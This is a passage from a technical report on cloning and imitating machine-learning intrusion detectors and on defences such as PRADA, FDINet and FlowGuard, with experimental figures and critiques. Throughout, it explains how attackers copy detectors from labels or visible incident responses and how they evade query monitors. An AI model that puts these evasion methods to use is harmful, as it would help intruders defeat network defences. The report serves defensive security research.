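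Hard labels make this a more realistic test than FMSA's, but the result is less certain than the scores make it look. In one case the researchers compared the 15 main features of the clone and the target directly and found eight in common, or 53%. The estimated score had been about 0.13 higher, so by the direct count this clone fell short of the 0.6 threshold for ending the attack. The counts of 400 to 3,600 samples also seem to leave out the queries needed for the comparison, since measuring how much the target relies on each feature requires sending it many inputs with swapped values. The experiments measured agreement on features but did not test whether the clones helped anyone evade the target.

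### Explanations as an extra source of answers

Some detectors explain their alerts, for example by listing how much each feature contributed. These explanations can reveal far more than a label. In a simple case worked out for this report, a detector computes a weighted sum and reports each feature's contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. An attacker who sees explanations for two inputs that differ in every feature can find each weight by dividing the change in the feature's contribution by the change in its value. With 115 features, two explained answers would reveal all the weights, whereas an attacker with only exact scores would need 116. Neural networks are harder to copy this way because a feature's contribution depends on the other features.

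Sánchez Collado argues in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (2026) that regulation will make such explanations more common. The EU's AI Act requires transparency from high-risk systems, including those in energy networks, and auditors and outside contractors may end up with the explanations. However, the dissertation's copying experiment doesn't use explanations from the target.

The target in that experiment was a random forest that detects replayed messages in S7, a Siemens protocol for industrial controllers. It classified one-minute windows of traffic from an electrical substation network, 773 of them normal and 1,284 containing attacks, with 98.86% accuracy. The simulated attacker sat between a controller and its master station and knew how the detector's features were built, perhaps from an insider. The attacker couldn't see the detector's answers directly, but inferred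 them from whether someone restarted or shut down a server as part of the incident response.

The attacker trained a small neural network on these inferred labels as a clone of the detector, then applied three explanation methods to it. These ranked packets per minute as the most influential feature, followed by particular byte sequences at the ends of packets. The attacker then replayed harmless packets with one of those endings. When this raised the feature by 1%, the detector's score fell to 92.39%. At 3% it fell to 70.06%, and at 5% to 68.44%. For comparison, labeling every window an attack would be correct for about 62% of the full dataset.

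The explanations here helped the attacker exploit the clone, but they revealed nothing about the target beyond what the clone had already learned. Sánchez Collado does not report the clone's fidelity, so it is unclear how closely the clone had to match the target. The more useful lesson for defenders may be that a visible incident response can act as a hard label.

### The Proofpoint email filter

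One copying attack succeeded against a commercial product, Proofpoint Email Protection, which is an email filter rather than a network detector. The filter scored incoming messages and wrote the scores into their headers. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, anyone who collected these scores from versions up to 8 September 2019 could build a "copy-cat" model and learn from it how to write emails that scored better.

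Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, released code for the attack alongside a talk at the DerbyCon security conference. They trained their copy on datasets of scored emails. AVID (2023), the AI Vulnerability Database, records that the researchers used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that got past the live system. The filter gave every word a number and marked a message as spam if the total was too low, so the researchers could learn which words to add or avoid.

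INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's official severity as 3.7 out of 10 (low) on the newer scale and 4.3 (medium) on the older one.

The case is good evidence that a copy made from a deployed product's answers can help defeat it. It is weaker evidence about network detectors, because the filter delivered a detailed score with each message, which any recipient could use as a soft label. The vulnerability records don't include how many emails the attack needed or how closely the copy matched the filter.

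### How much traffic an attacker would need

Sample counts from datasets full of attacks can be misleading, because alerts are rare on a working network. The hypothetical detector used earlier raises 109 alerts per 100,000 flows. An attacker who sent it random traffic with the usual mix would need about 46,000 flows (50 divided by 0.00109) to collect 50 alerts, about 46 of which would be false alarms.

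The table applies the same rate to the sample sizes in the experiments above. It is only an illustration, because each experiment used its own mix of traffic.

| Experiment | Labelled samples | Alerts expected in as many random flows |
|---|---|---|
| *FMSA*, starting examples | 50 | 0.05 |
| Moreira and colleagues, smallest attack | 400 | 0.4 |
| Moreira and colleagues, largest attack | 3,600 | 4 |
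| Pastrana and colleagues, smallest traffic set | 33,580 | 37 |

About two in three random samples of 400 flows would contain no alerts, and a clone trained on such a sample would probably learn never to raise one. FMSA's setting is even harder to reproduce this way. If one of its ten classes is harmless traffic, the attacker needs five examples of each of nine attacks. The hypothetical detector catches nine intrusions a day, so collecting these 45 examples would take at least five days and half a million flows, and longer if some of the attacks were rare.

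An attacker could send known attacks instead of random traffic. The detector catches nine in ten of them, so the attacker would need only about 56 flows to trigger 50 alerts. But each alert goes to an analyst who normally sees 109 a day, and all 50 would be genuine and could point to the attacker's machines. The attacker could ignore that risk only when testing a purchased copy in a laboratory.

### Whether outsiders can see the answers

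All of these methods assume that the attacker learns what the detector decided, but outsiders on a live network usually don't. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that unless the detector blocks traffic automatically, an attacker has to wait for staff to review an alert and act on it, and then guess which traffic prompted the action. In the research they surveyed, every paper that let the attacker query a detector also assumed that the attacker saw each result.

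elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, add that copying may be pointless even for someone who can see the answers. An intruder with enough control to read a detector's output could simply try variations of an attack until one got through. They reviewed work published since 2022 and found three approaches to evasion with some claim to be practical. Only one of them relies on how the detector responds.

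A 2025 attack by Ennaji and colleagues infers the detector's behaviour from indirect signs such as response times, processor use and dropped packets. elShehaby and Matrawy consider it feasible but fragile. The signs vary with network load and hardware, which the attacker doesn't control, and the attacker must stay on the network for a long time to collect enough of them, which makes discovery more likely. Sánchez Collado's attacker, who watched for server restarts, also relies on indirect signs and would mislabel any restart that had another cause.

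Copying a detector can still be useful when an attacker could find evasions by trial and error, because trial and error requires lasting access. Someone who got into the console for one afternoon could save a record of past traffic and alerts, train a clone on it and test attacks on the clone for weeks without raising new alerts. A clone is also more useful to an attacker who has several targets with the same product, since the attacker only has to make it once.

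Someone who can read the model file doesn't need the detector's answers to copy it. Sánchez Collado observes that detectors seldom have a public interface for queries, so thieves are more likely to use insiders or malware to take the file. A second experiment in the dissertation starts after such a theft and tests how an intruder might smuggle out the model's details by hiding them in images of network traffic that an organisation shares with its partners.

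### How quickly a clone goes out of date

If the defender retrains the detector, a clone may no longer match it. elShehaby and Matrawy tested a related effect on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of staged attacks. They trained three types of detector and retrained each one daily on a mixture of old and new data. They then used the first day's model to compute evasive changes and tested them on that model and the next two days' models.

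FGSM, an attack that nudges every feature in the direction that most increases the model's error, cut a simple neural network's accuracy from 99.7% to 75.6% on the first day. With the same outdated knowledge, the attack left the next day's model at 93.8% and the following day's at 96.6%. A linear support vector machine dropped from 99.8% to 15.0% but recovered completely after one retraining.

The recovery wasn't always complete. Against a stronger method, PGD, which repeats the nudge in small steps, the neural network's detection of malicious samples fell from 100% to 50.1%. It recovered to 89.6% the next day but slipped to 86.1% the day after, so after two rounds of retraining the detector still missed about one malicious sample in seven.

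The attacker in this experiment had full knowledge of the first day's model, used no clones, and altered feature lists directly. elShehaby and Matrawy chose such a powerful attacker deliberately, arguing that if basic retraining weakens the strongest attack, it should also weaken more realistic ones. That is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow, because an attack tuned to one model might be unusually sensitive to small changes in it, while an attacker working from an imperfect clone could look for changes that fool several clones at once. The experiment also covered only three days.

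Retraining makes slow copying harder. If an attacker hid random queries in the hypothetical network's traffic at a rate of 1,000 flows a day, or 1% of the total, collecting 50 alerts would take about 46 days. If the defender retrained the detector every day, the answers would come from 46 different models, and the clone would have to learn from answers that may contradict each other. With monthly retraining, they would come from only two or three models. An attack that really needed just a few queries would be least affected, which is the best argument for FMSA's approach despite its drawbacks.

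An attacker who bought the product could install each vendor update in the laboratory and copy the model again. That would keep the clone current as long as every customer runs the same model. If each detector also learns from its own network's traffic, the laboratory detector and the target will diverge, and the attacker will need traffic similar to the target's as much as the detector's answers.

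## Imitating a detector without seeing its answers

An attacker who can't see a detector's answers may still be able to train a similar detector. An anomaly detector learns what normal behaviour looks like, and its owner is rarely the only one who can observe that behaviour. Anyone who records similar traffic and trains a similar model on it should get a similar detector. A classifier is harder to imitate this way because it also learns from labelled attacks, so the attacker would need similar examples.

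### Four assumptions behind a surrogate

A surrogate should give the same answers if its training data, features, type of model and threshold are all close enough to the target's.

This argument works best for ordinary traffic. Both models learned to give normal traffic low scores, so they will usually agree on it. But the attacker wants to know how the target scores an intrusion, and training on normal traffic doesn't directly determine the scores of inputs unlike the training data. Two models could agree on nearly all normal traffic and still disagree about an attack. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar gap in agreement between ordinary images and random noise when they copied an image classifier.

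The experiments below measure how often altered attacks get past the target, which is closer to transferability than to fidelity. They indicate whether an imitation was good enough to help an attacker, but not how closely it matched the detector.

### Surrogates for detectors in cars

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues tested surrogates on the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic control units (*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, 2025). CAN traffic is unencrypted and every device on the bus receives every message, so an attacker who controls one device can record normal traffic.

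The targets were six anomaly detectors. Two were autoencoders, one scoring single messages and the other, CANdito, scoring windows of 40 messages. The other four predicted each message from the previous 39 and treated a large prediction error as a sign of attack. The researchers used two public datasets. They added simulated attacks to ReCAN, which contains over two hours of driving in one car. Car Hacking contains attacks carried out in a real vehicle.

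The researchers compared three attackers: one with the target model, one with only its training data, and one with neither. To simulate the third, they split each dataset in two and trained the surrogate models on one part and the targets on the other. They altered malicious messages to get past the attacker's model, then tested them on the targets. The table gives the average change in recall, the share of malicious messages detected, in percentage points.

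| Method of altering messages | Exact model known | Only training data known | Only similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (largest changes) | −30.9 | −10.4 | −10.4 |
| L2 BIM | −20.1 | −5.7 | −5.2 |
| Decay BIM (smallest changes) | −7.8 | −0.8 | −2.0 |

A surrogate trained on similar data helped, but with DeepFool it was only about a third as effective as having the target model. Longari and colleagues conclude that having only the training data is closer to having no information than to knowing the model.

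The detailed results are less clear about the value of having the target's training data. In one simulated attack, a signal drifts gradually towards a false value. When the surrogate and target were different predictors, L2 BIM cut recall by 18 to 31 points if the attacker had the target's training data, but by only 6 to 15 points with separate data. In another attack, which drives a signal to its minimum, some detectors' recall rose by 12 to 17 points after changes that averaged roughly zero. Such tiny changes shouldn't raise recall that much, so the figures before and after may not be comparable. If so, the averages could understate the advantage of having the target's training data.

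Longari and colleagues also report that using the same type of model as the target brought no noticeable benefit when the training data differed. The exception is again the attack that drives a signal to its minimum, where the two stronger methods cut recall by 34 to 42 points when the surrogate and target were the same type of predictor, and by about 16 to 22 points when the types differed.

A good detector also wasn't necessarily a good surrogate. CANdito was the hardest detector to evade, but attacks prepared on a CANdito surrogate with separate data lowered recall by only 0.2 points on average, compared with 7 to 9 points for attacks prepared on the predictors. Results varied greatly between attacks. Using a surrogate that scored single messages cut recall from 100% to about 15% for five of the six detectors in one of the two Car Hacking attacks, but had no effect in the other.

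These figures probably overstate what the attacker gains. Some altered messages evaded detection only because they had become almost identical to normal ones, so the attack no longer had any effect.

### When the surrogate is a different kind of model

Changing the model type matters much more when the change is from neural networks to decision trees. In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks transfer between model types on public network traffic. Most of their targets were classifiers, but two were anomaly detectors, including the model used in Kitsune.

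Altered attacks fooled other neural networks about half the time when the surrogate was a simple neural network. On two parts of CICIDS2017, the altered attacks fooled XGBoost only 0.64% and 3.40% of the time. XGBoost is a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the models' boundaries between harmless and malicious traffic. A neural network's score usually changes gradually as a feature changes. A decision tree compares the feature with fixed values, and its output changes only when the feature crosses one of them. Suppose a tree checks whether a flow lasts more than 2 seconds. Lengthening the flow from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds could change a neural network's score but would not change that tree's output.

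Two detectors can therefore both be accurate and agree on most ordinary traffic, yet respond very differently to altered attacks. On a dataset of Mirai botnet traffic, the neural network scored 0.94 and XGBoost 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Attacks altered by one method evaded the neural network 90% of the time, XGBoost 7% of the time and a random forest never.

Tree-based detectors are still vulnerable. Attacks prepared on XGBoost transferred well to random forests and vice versa. On the Mirai data, attacks prepared on a surrogate that combined neural networks and trees fooled XGBoost 59% of the time and the random forest 63% of the time. The low figures for XGBoost therefore reflect a poor match between surrogate and target, and an attacker who doesn't know the target's type can reduce the risk of a mismatch by combining several types in one surrogate.

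Attacks built with the combined surrogate also evaded Kitsune's model 70% of the time and the other anomaly detector 57% of the time on the same data. Zhang and colleagues still list limited success against anomaly detectors as a weakness of their method. The attacker also has to do more than record normal traffic, because the surrogate's classifiers learn from labelled attacks.

The same experiments tested how much the attacker needs to know about the target's features. Across five targets, the success rate ranged from 47% to 78% when the attacker knew 20% of the features, and from 57% to nearly 100% when the attacker knew 40%. Zhang and colleagues explain these results by noting that their attack changes only a few features, which strongly influence the models and are easy to exploit. Attacks transferred better between models that relied on the same such features, so knowing a few of the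 right features may be enough.

Attackers also reached success rates of 90% to 96% with a surrogate trained on only 1% of the target's training set. This is close to a best case for the attacker, because the surrogate was the same type of model as the target and its data came from the target's own training set.

In a further test on 12 servers in a laboratory, the attacker knew 10% of the data and half the features. Detection rates for four kinds of attack fell from 92–98% to 5–16%. The traffic came from a working network, but the researchers simulated the user activity and made half the flows malicious. Their method alters lists of features, and they acknowledge that turning these changes back into real traffic can be difficult.

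### Imitating normal readings instead of the detector

Some attackers may not need a surrogate. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies detectors that monitor sensor readings from water systems. The attacker disturbs the physical process and falsifies the readings sent to the control room. When the attacker has no access to the detector, an autoencoder learns what normal readings look like and turns abnormal ones into plausible normal ones. The researchers stress that this autoencoder imitates the water system rather than the detector.

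The attack was tested against an autoencoder on two datasets. BATADAL contains simulated data from a water network with 43 sensors, including a year of normal operation. WADI comes from a real testbed in Singapore with 82 sensors and includes 14 days of normal operation.

| Attacker | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Imitates normal readings, no access to the detector | 0.14 | 0.31 |
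| Knows the detector fully | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Full knowledge of the detector gave attackers no advantage on the simulated system. It helped them a lot on the real testbed, although imitating normal readings without that knowledge still more than halved the detector's recall.

The same approach worked on two other kinds of neural network trained on BATADAL, reducing recall from 0.63 to 0.12 for one and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the other. The contrast with XGBoost makes sense, because the attack aims for the normal behaviour that all three detectors learned and doesn't depend on guessing how a particular model will respond to a small change. However, all three were neural networks trained on the same system, so the result may not extend to very different detectors.

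The attacker didn't need all the normal data either. On BATADAL, the detector's recall was 0.16 when the attacker had a quarter of the data and 0.22 when the attacker had 5%, or about 18 days. For 5% of the WADI data, roughly 17 hours, Erba and colleagues give two conflicting figures, 0.24 and 0.50. They drew these samples at random from the whole recording. An attacker who watched for 18 days in a row would have the same amount of data but could miss seasonal changes.

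The detector's recall also depended on which sensors the attacker could access. When the attacker could see and change only the readings from one controller, recall fell to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. Replaying old normal readings from all 43 BATADAL sensors reduced recall to zero, but replaying readings from only 25 raised it to 0.94, compared with 0.60 without concealment. Recall rose because the detector had learned how the sensors vary together, and the replayed readings no longer fitted the remaining ones.

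Erba and colleagues also ran a live test on the WADI testbed. The detector caught four of five disturbances without concealment and none with it.

The water system is unusually well suited to this kind of imitation because the damage happens in the physical process, which the readings only measure. An attacker can falsify the readings without stopping the attack. On a computer network, the traffic is often the attack itself, so replacing it with normal traffic would also remove the attack. Longari and colleagues ran into this problem when their altered car messages became almost normal.

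An attacker who only imitates normal readings also cannot learn which intrusions a detector misses. Learning this requires some model of the detector, so even a poor surrogate is useful.

### What an outsider may not know

These experiments mostly assume that the attacker's data resembles the target's. Longari and colleagues suggest that an attacker record data from a similar car, perhaps of the same make and model, but they trained their surrogates and targets on different parts of the same dataset. Erba and colleagues took the attacker's and the detector's data from the same water system, and Zhang and colleagues took both from the same network. Wagner and Soto argued that similarly configured machines behave alike, while Kitsune's designers argued that what counts as normal traffic depends on the local network. None of the surrogates was tested at a different site, so these results can't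 settle that disagreement.

A vendor could seriously hinder imitation by keeping its detector's features secret. An attacker who records packets can still calculate many common features, and Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers often publish the ones they use. But if the detector also uses each user's login history, for example, an attacker who sees only network traffic can't reproduce that part of the detector.

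The threshold is hard to infer from normal traffic because it partly reflects how many false alarms the defender will accept. Suppose a surrogate computes the same scores as the target on the hypothetical network with 99,990 harmless flows a day. If the target's threshold flags 0.5% of them and the surrogate's flags 0.1%, the target raises about 500 false alarms a day and the surrogate about 100. They still agree on 99.6% of harmless flows, but the surrogate misses about 400 of the 500 that the target flags. An intrusion that scores between the two thresholds would look safe to the attacker but trigger an alert from the target.

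Kitsune's threshold could be especially hard to guess, because one odd packet in training can raise it. An attacker can allow for this by aiming for errors well below the surrogate's threshold. In one WADI attack that Erba and colleagues graphed, the imitated readings produced errors close to zero for most of the attack, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. For network attacks, a larger safety margin may require changes that make the attack useless.

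A surrogate can also go out of date as normal behaviour changes or the defender retrains the detector. ReCAN covers about two hours of driving and WADI two weeks of normal operation, both too short to show much about long-term change. An attacker with a clone can send a few new queries to check whether it still matches the detector, but one with only a surrogate can just keep recording traffic and retraining, which won't reveal whether the defender has changed the features or moved the threshold.

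## Noticing and hindering attempts to copy a detector

An attacker has to query a detector to clone it, so the defender can look for suspicious patterns across many queries, judge each query by its content, or limit and distort the answers. Researchers designed most of these defences for online services that sell a model's answers to registered clients, and tested them on image classifiers.

A network detector resembles such a service only if people or programs can submit traffic to it for a verdict, for example through an internal interface in a security operations centre. None of these defences would detect an attacker who experiments offline on a purchased copy of the product, because the defender never sees those queries.

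### PRADA: distances between queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed monitoring the distances between a client's queries. Many cloning attacks start with a few real examples and alter them by a fixed step, so a large share of the queries lie at nearly the same distance from an earlier one. The distances between an ordinary client's queries should instead roughly follow a normal distribution.

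For each new query, PRADA finds the distance to the closest stored query from the same client that the model put in the same class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are over three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ reflect the spacing expected in a sorted sample from a bell curve. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the distances fit a bell curve poorly. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold that the defender sets using harmless queries.

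On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false positives. On a model that recognizes road signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false positives but missed one attack. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, but also triggered many false positives when a client sent successive pictures of the same sign, as an approaching car would. Runs of similar network flows could also cause false positives.

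PRADA did worse against attacks that choose queries differently. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested it on batches of 500 queries from six attacks. PRADA caught at least 97% of batches from the two attacks that alter real examples, but at most 39% from the other four. In *ES Attack* (2020), it flagged none of 300,000 synthetic digit images.

An attacker who knows about PRADA can also add dummy queries to make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes 3 to 10 extra queries for each useful one. In one case, hiding 1,600 queries required 14,274 dummies. The true number could be higher, because they worked out which distances were needed without finding inputs that produced them. An easier method is to spread the queries over many clients, which they acknowledge defeats PRADA. An attack as small as FMSA's ten-query test would be over before PRADA had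 enough distances to analyse.

A defender can also estimate how much each client could have learned about the model. The Extraction Monitor tool trains its own clone on each client's queries and warns the defender when the clone matches the model too closely. Yao and colleagues found that it gave high readings for harmless clients too, because ordinary queries also contain information about the model. It gave low readings for two attacks that use synthetic data.

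### FDINet: activations inside the model

Yao and colleagues' defence, FDINet, uses the target model's activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes between input and output. The defender first picks "anchors", training examples the model classifies with high confidence. At several layers, FDINet then measures the distance between a query's activations and those of each anchor in the query's predicted class. With 100 anchors and five layers, this gives 500 distances per query.

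A small classifier uses these distances to label the query harmless or suspicious. It learns from the target's training data and from a second dataset that stands in for an attacker's queries. Since a single query is weak evidence, FDINet checks queries in batches of 50 and raises an alarm if the share labelled suspicious exceeds a threshold.

In its designers' tests on four image datasets, FDINet caught 80% to 100% of attackers' batches of 50 queries, with a false positive rate of at most 4.1%. It did worst when the attacker's images overlapped with the target's training data. An attacker who knew the defence and had some of the training data could adjust each query so that its activations resembled an anchor's. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced detection of one attack from 80% to between 32% and 51%. Detection rates stayed about the same for most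 attacks that used altered or synthetic images.

FDINet also tries to identify clients working together by testing whether their distances differ significantly. In a simulation with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 were colluding, it classified more than 91% of pairs correctly. But each client sent 50,000 queries, so the simulation provides little evidence about an attacker who sends only a few from each account.

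The method also requires a neural network. A random forest has no layers of activations to compare, so a defender with a tree-based detector would need a different measure.

### FlowGuard: the likelihood of each query

In June 2026, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues proposed *FlowGuard*, a filter for intrusion detectors in energy systems. It sits in front of the detector and blocks queries that look unlike legitimate data. FlowGuard judges each query separately, so it doesn't matter which client sent the query.

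The filter is a continuous normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data through a smooth, reversible movement. To score a query x, FlowGuard runs the movement backwards to find the noise z₀ from which x would have come. The score is the log-likelihood

log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z) dt.

The first term measures how typical z₀ is of the noise, which follows a bell curve. The second corrects for how much the movement f stretches or squeezes the space along the way. FlowGuard blocks the query if its score is below a threshold chosen from the scores of legitimate data.

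In a ten-query illustration, five legitimate images scored between about 8,479 and 16,886, and five attack queries scored between about −1,504 and −1,349, so a threshold of 5,000 separated the two groups. The gap may not always be this clear because, as Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge, models of this kind sometimes assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar data than to their training data. FlowGuard would not block a query with an unusually high score.

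The table compares the F1 scores of FlowGuard, PRADA and FDINet against MAZE and DisGUIDE, two attacks that generate synthetic queries without any real data. It gives scores for two settings, one in which a single client sent all the queries and one in which the attacker spread them over 100 clients.

| Defence | Attack | Caught, one client | Caught, 100 clients | False positives | F1, one client | F1, 100 clients |
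|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | MAZE | 84.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.913 | 0 |
| PRADA | DisGUIDE | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.909 | 0 |
| FDINet | MAZE | 54.5% | 50.0% | 53% | 0.525 | 0.493 |
| FDINet | DisGUIDE | 100% | 100% | 53% | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| FlowGuard | MAZE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 17% | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| FlowGuard | DisGUIDE | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0.919 | 0.919 |

Of the three, only FlowGuard caught nearly all the queries from both attacks, no matter how the attacker distributed them. With a single client, though, PRADA had a slightly higher F1 against MAZE because it flagged no legitimate queries.

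The test targeted a classifier of CIFAR-10 images and used no intrusion data. Each comparison was a single run with 200 attack queries and 200 clean ones. When 200 queries are spread over 100 clients, each client sends two. PRADA needs more than 100 queries from the same client, so its score of zero follows from its design.

FDINet's poor result is harder to explain. It flagged about as many clean queries as MAZE queries, whereas its designers reported a false positive rate of at most 4.1% on the same dataset. The comparison used different attacks and target models, and it scored queries individually, although FDINet is meant to judge batches of 50. Either difference could account for some of the gap.

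The 200 queries are also a tiny part of a real MAZE attack. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) gave the attacker soft labels and a default budget of 30 million queries, with 2,048 in each round of training. The FlowGuard test therefore measured whether the queries looked unusual, but not whether blocking them would have prevented a good copy. An attacker could also train the query generator to get past the filter, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave this possibility to future work.

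### What 17% false positives would mean

At a false positive rate of 17%, FlowGuard would block 17,000 of every 100,000 legitimate queries. The rate is based on only 200 clean images, 34 of which were wrongly flagged. A standard calculation made for this report gives a 95% range of roughly 12% to 23%, or 12,000 to 23,000 blocked queries. This range does not include the added uncertainty of applying a result from photographs to network traffic.

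If an attacker hid 200 MAZE queries among those 100,000, FlowGuard would catch 193 of them, but only about 1.1% of all blocked queries would come from the attacker. In the experiment, that share was 85% because half of all queries were attacks.

The defender could lower the threshold to block fewer legitimate queries. That might let few additional DisGUIDE queries through, because they nearly always scored lower than the clean ones. The scores of MAZE queries overlapped more with those of clean queries, so a lower threshold would probably let more of them through.

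### Blocking unfamiliar inputs that a detector should examine

An image service can reasonably refuse an input that looks like noise, but an intrusion detector is meant to examine strange traffic. FlowGuard learns from the same kind of data as the detector. If that data includes labelled attacks, the filter may pass familiar attacks to the detector but could still block new ones. An analyst who submitted a suspicious recording would then be refused a verdict in the cases where it matters most.

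If the detector is an anomaly detector, the filter would largely duplicate its job. Each visible refusal would also give an attacker a hard label. The attacker could use these labels to copy the filter, and the copy might resemble the anomaly detector closely enough to be useful.

It might be safer to let the detector examine every input and apply the filter only to the answer. An unfamiliar query would still trigger an alert on the administrators' console, but the sender would get no answer. Nobody tested this arrangement in the studies discussed here, and it wouldn't work where the detector blocks traffic automatically, because the blocking reveals the answer.

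FlowGuard also depends on the attacker sending unrealistic queries. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MISLEADER* that this assumption is becoming less reliable, because modern models learn from diverse data and attackers can often send only a few queries. They propose answering queries with an ensemble of models trained to be accurate on ordinary inputs but harder to copy.

Even a little real data can make an attacker's queries more realistic. Kariyappa and colleagues built a version of MAZE that uses 100 real examples to bring its synthetic queries closer to the target's training data. It needed between half and one twenty-fourth as many queries as the original MAZE. In their cloning attack, Moreira and colleagues sent the detector real traffic samples, which a filter like FlowGuard should mostly accept.

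### Limiting the number of answers

A cap on queries works best against attacks that need many of them. If each client is limited to 1,000 queries a day, one client would take about 82 years to send MAZE's default 30 million, and an attacker with 100 clients would take 300 days. But Moreira and colleagues' smallest attack used 400 labelled samples, which would fit within one client's limit for the first day.

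Charging for queries has a similar limitation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a simple linear classifier with 64 features using 900 queries, which would have cost 9 cents at Amazon's prices at the time.

On a live network, the detector has to examine all the traffic, so a defender can limit only the answers an attacker gets. If the attacker gets those answers by seeing what is automatically blocked, limiting them means letting some detected attacks continue.

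### Why distorting probabilities doesn't protect hard labels

Some defences change the probabilities in a soft label to disrupt the clone's training. They usually keep the most likely class the same so that honest clients still get the right decision. Suppose a detector computes 90% "attack" and 10% "normal", but reports 60% and 40%. An attacker who ignores the probabilities and records "attack" loses only the extra detail. *D-ADD* (2025) concludes that such distortion offers almost no protection against attacks that use only hard labels. These defences do not apply to detectors that return only hard labels.

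Rounding a model's output probabilities or withholding some of them can have little effect, even on an attack that uses them as soft labels. In *ES Attack*, rounding the probabilities lowered the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.8% to 80.3%, while reporting only the highest ones lowered it to 69.6%. On handwritten digits, both measures made the clone more accurate.

Hiding the probabilities altogether may still be worthwhile. Juuti and colleagues found that a copy trained on hard labels agreed with the target about as often as one trained on probabilities, but altered inputs prepared using the hard-label copy were less likely to fool the target. An attacker who wants to evade a detector could care more about fooling it than about how often the copy agrees with it.

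A defender who returns only hard labels could still flip some of them at random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that this only slows the attacker down if every answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The attacker can repeat each query and take the most common answer. If an attack needs q queries without flipping, and the probability of a flip is at most ρ, the number needed with flipping is

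8 / (1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. In their experiment with the 64-feature classifier, a more efficient method needed 36,546 queries when 40% of labels were flipped, compared with 900 when none were. The cost rose from 9 cents to $3.65.

Flipping labels would harm a detector at a much lower rate than it would take to stop an attacker. If the hypothetical detector flipped 10% of its answers, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and hide about one of the nine intrusions it now catches. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* tested a 10% flip rate against its own copying attack, which still did better than the other methods. The defender could avoid the harm by sending the true answers to the console and flipping only those given to outside clients, but legitimate clients would get some wrong answers.

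Label flips that depend on the input are harder to average out. One such defence draws a new classifier for each query from a distribution of similar ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that it defeated the best methods for choosing queries, but not ordinary training on a fixed set of queries. They suggest that preventing copying may require giving up some accuracy.

### Perturbing traffic features against silent probing

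*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, December 2025) proposed a defence against silent probing, in which an attacker infers a detector's outputs from signs such as response times. The method, Adaptive Feature Poisoning, slightly changes the traffic features before the detector classifies them, to make the attacker's observations unreliable.

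The defence first records normal traffic along with signals such as processor use and response time. When those signals suddenly shift, it finds the features that have moved away from their usual values and adds random noise to them, so a 600-byte packet might be recorded as 603 bytes. A feature that has deviated by δᵢ gets noise between −εᵢ and εᵢ, where εᵢ = ε_base + αδᵢ. The constant α sets how much the noise range grows with the deviation.

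Ennaji and colleagues tested the method on a random forest with 1,314,720 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the public dataset of staged attacks. During silent probing, the defence raised the detector's accuracy from 85.2% to 89.1%, but the share of attacks detected fell from 18% to 3%. Attacks make up 143,849 of the flows, so by this report's calculation, a program that never alerts would also be 89.1% accurate. The gain in accuracy therefore does not show that the detector became more useful.

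The paper also reports 99.25% accuracy when the defence switches on only in response to suspicious signals. That is the detector's accuracy without any attack, and the defence had altered only 100 flows. The experiments didn't measure how closely a copy trained by the attacker would match the detector with and without the added noise, which would be the most direct test of whether the defence confuses an attacker.

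### Surrogates trained without queries

PRADA, FDINet, FlowGuard, query limits and distorted answers do nothing to stop an attacker from training a surrogate, because training one requires no queries to the real detector. Adaptive Feature Poisoning can interfere only after the training, when the attacker sends altered traffic to the real detector.

Ennaji and colleagues tested that later stage too. Traffic prepared on a surrogate reduced the detector's accuracy to 25.5%, mainly because the detector labelled 83% of harmless flows as attacks. With the defence on, they report an accuracy of 61.5% in their results table but 89.1% in their discussion. The defence reduced the false alarms, but the table also shows that the share of attacks detected fell from 95% to 42%.

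## Replacing the model that a detector runs

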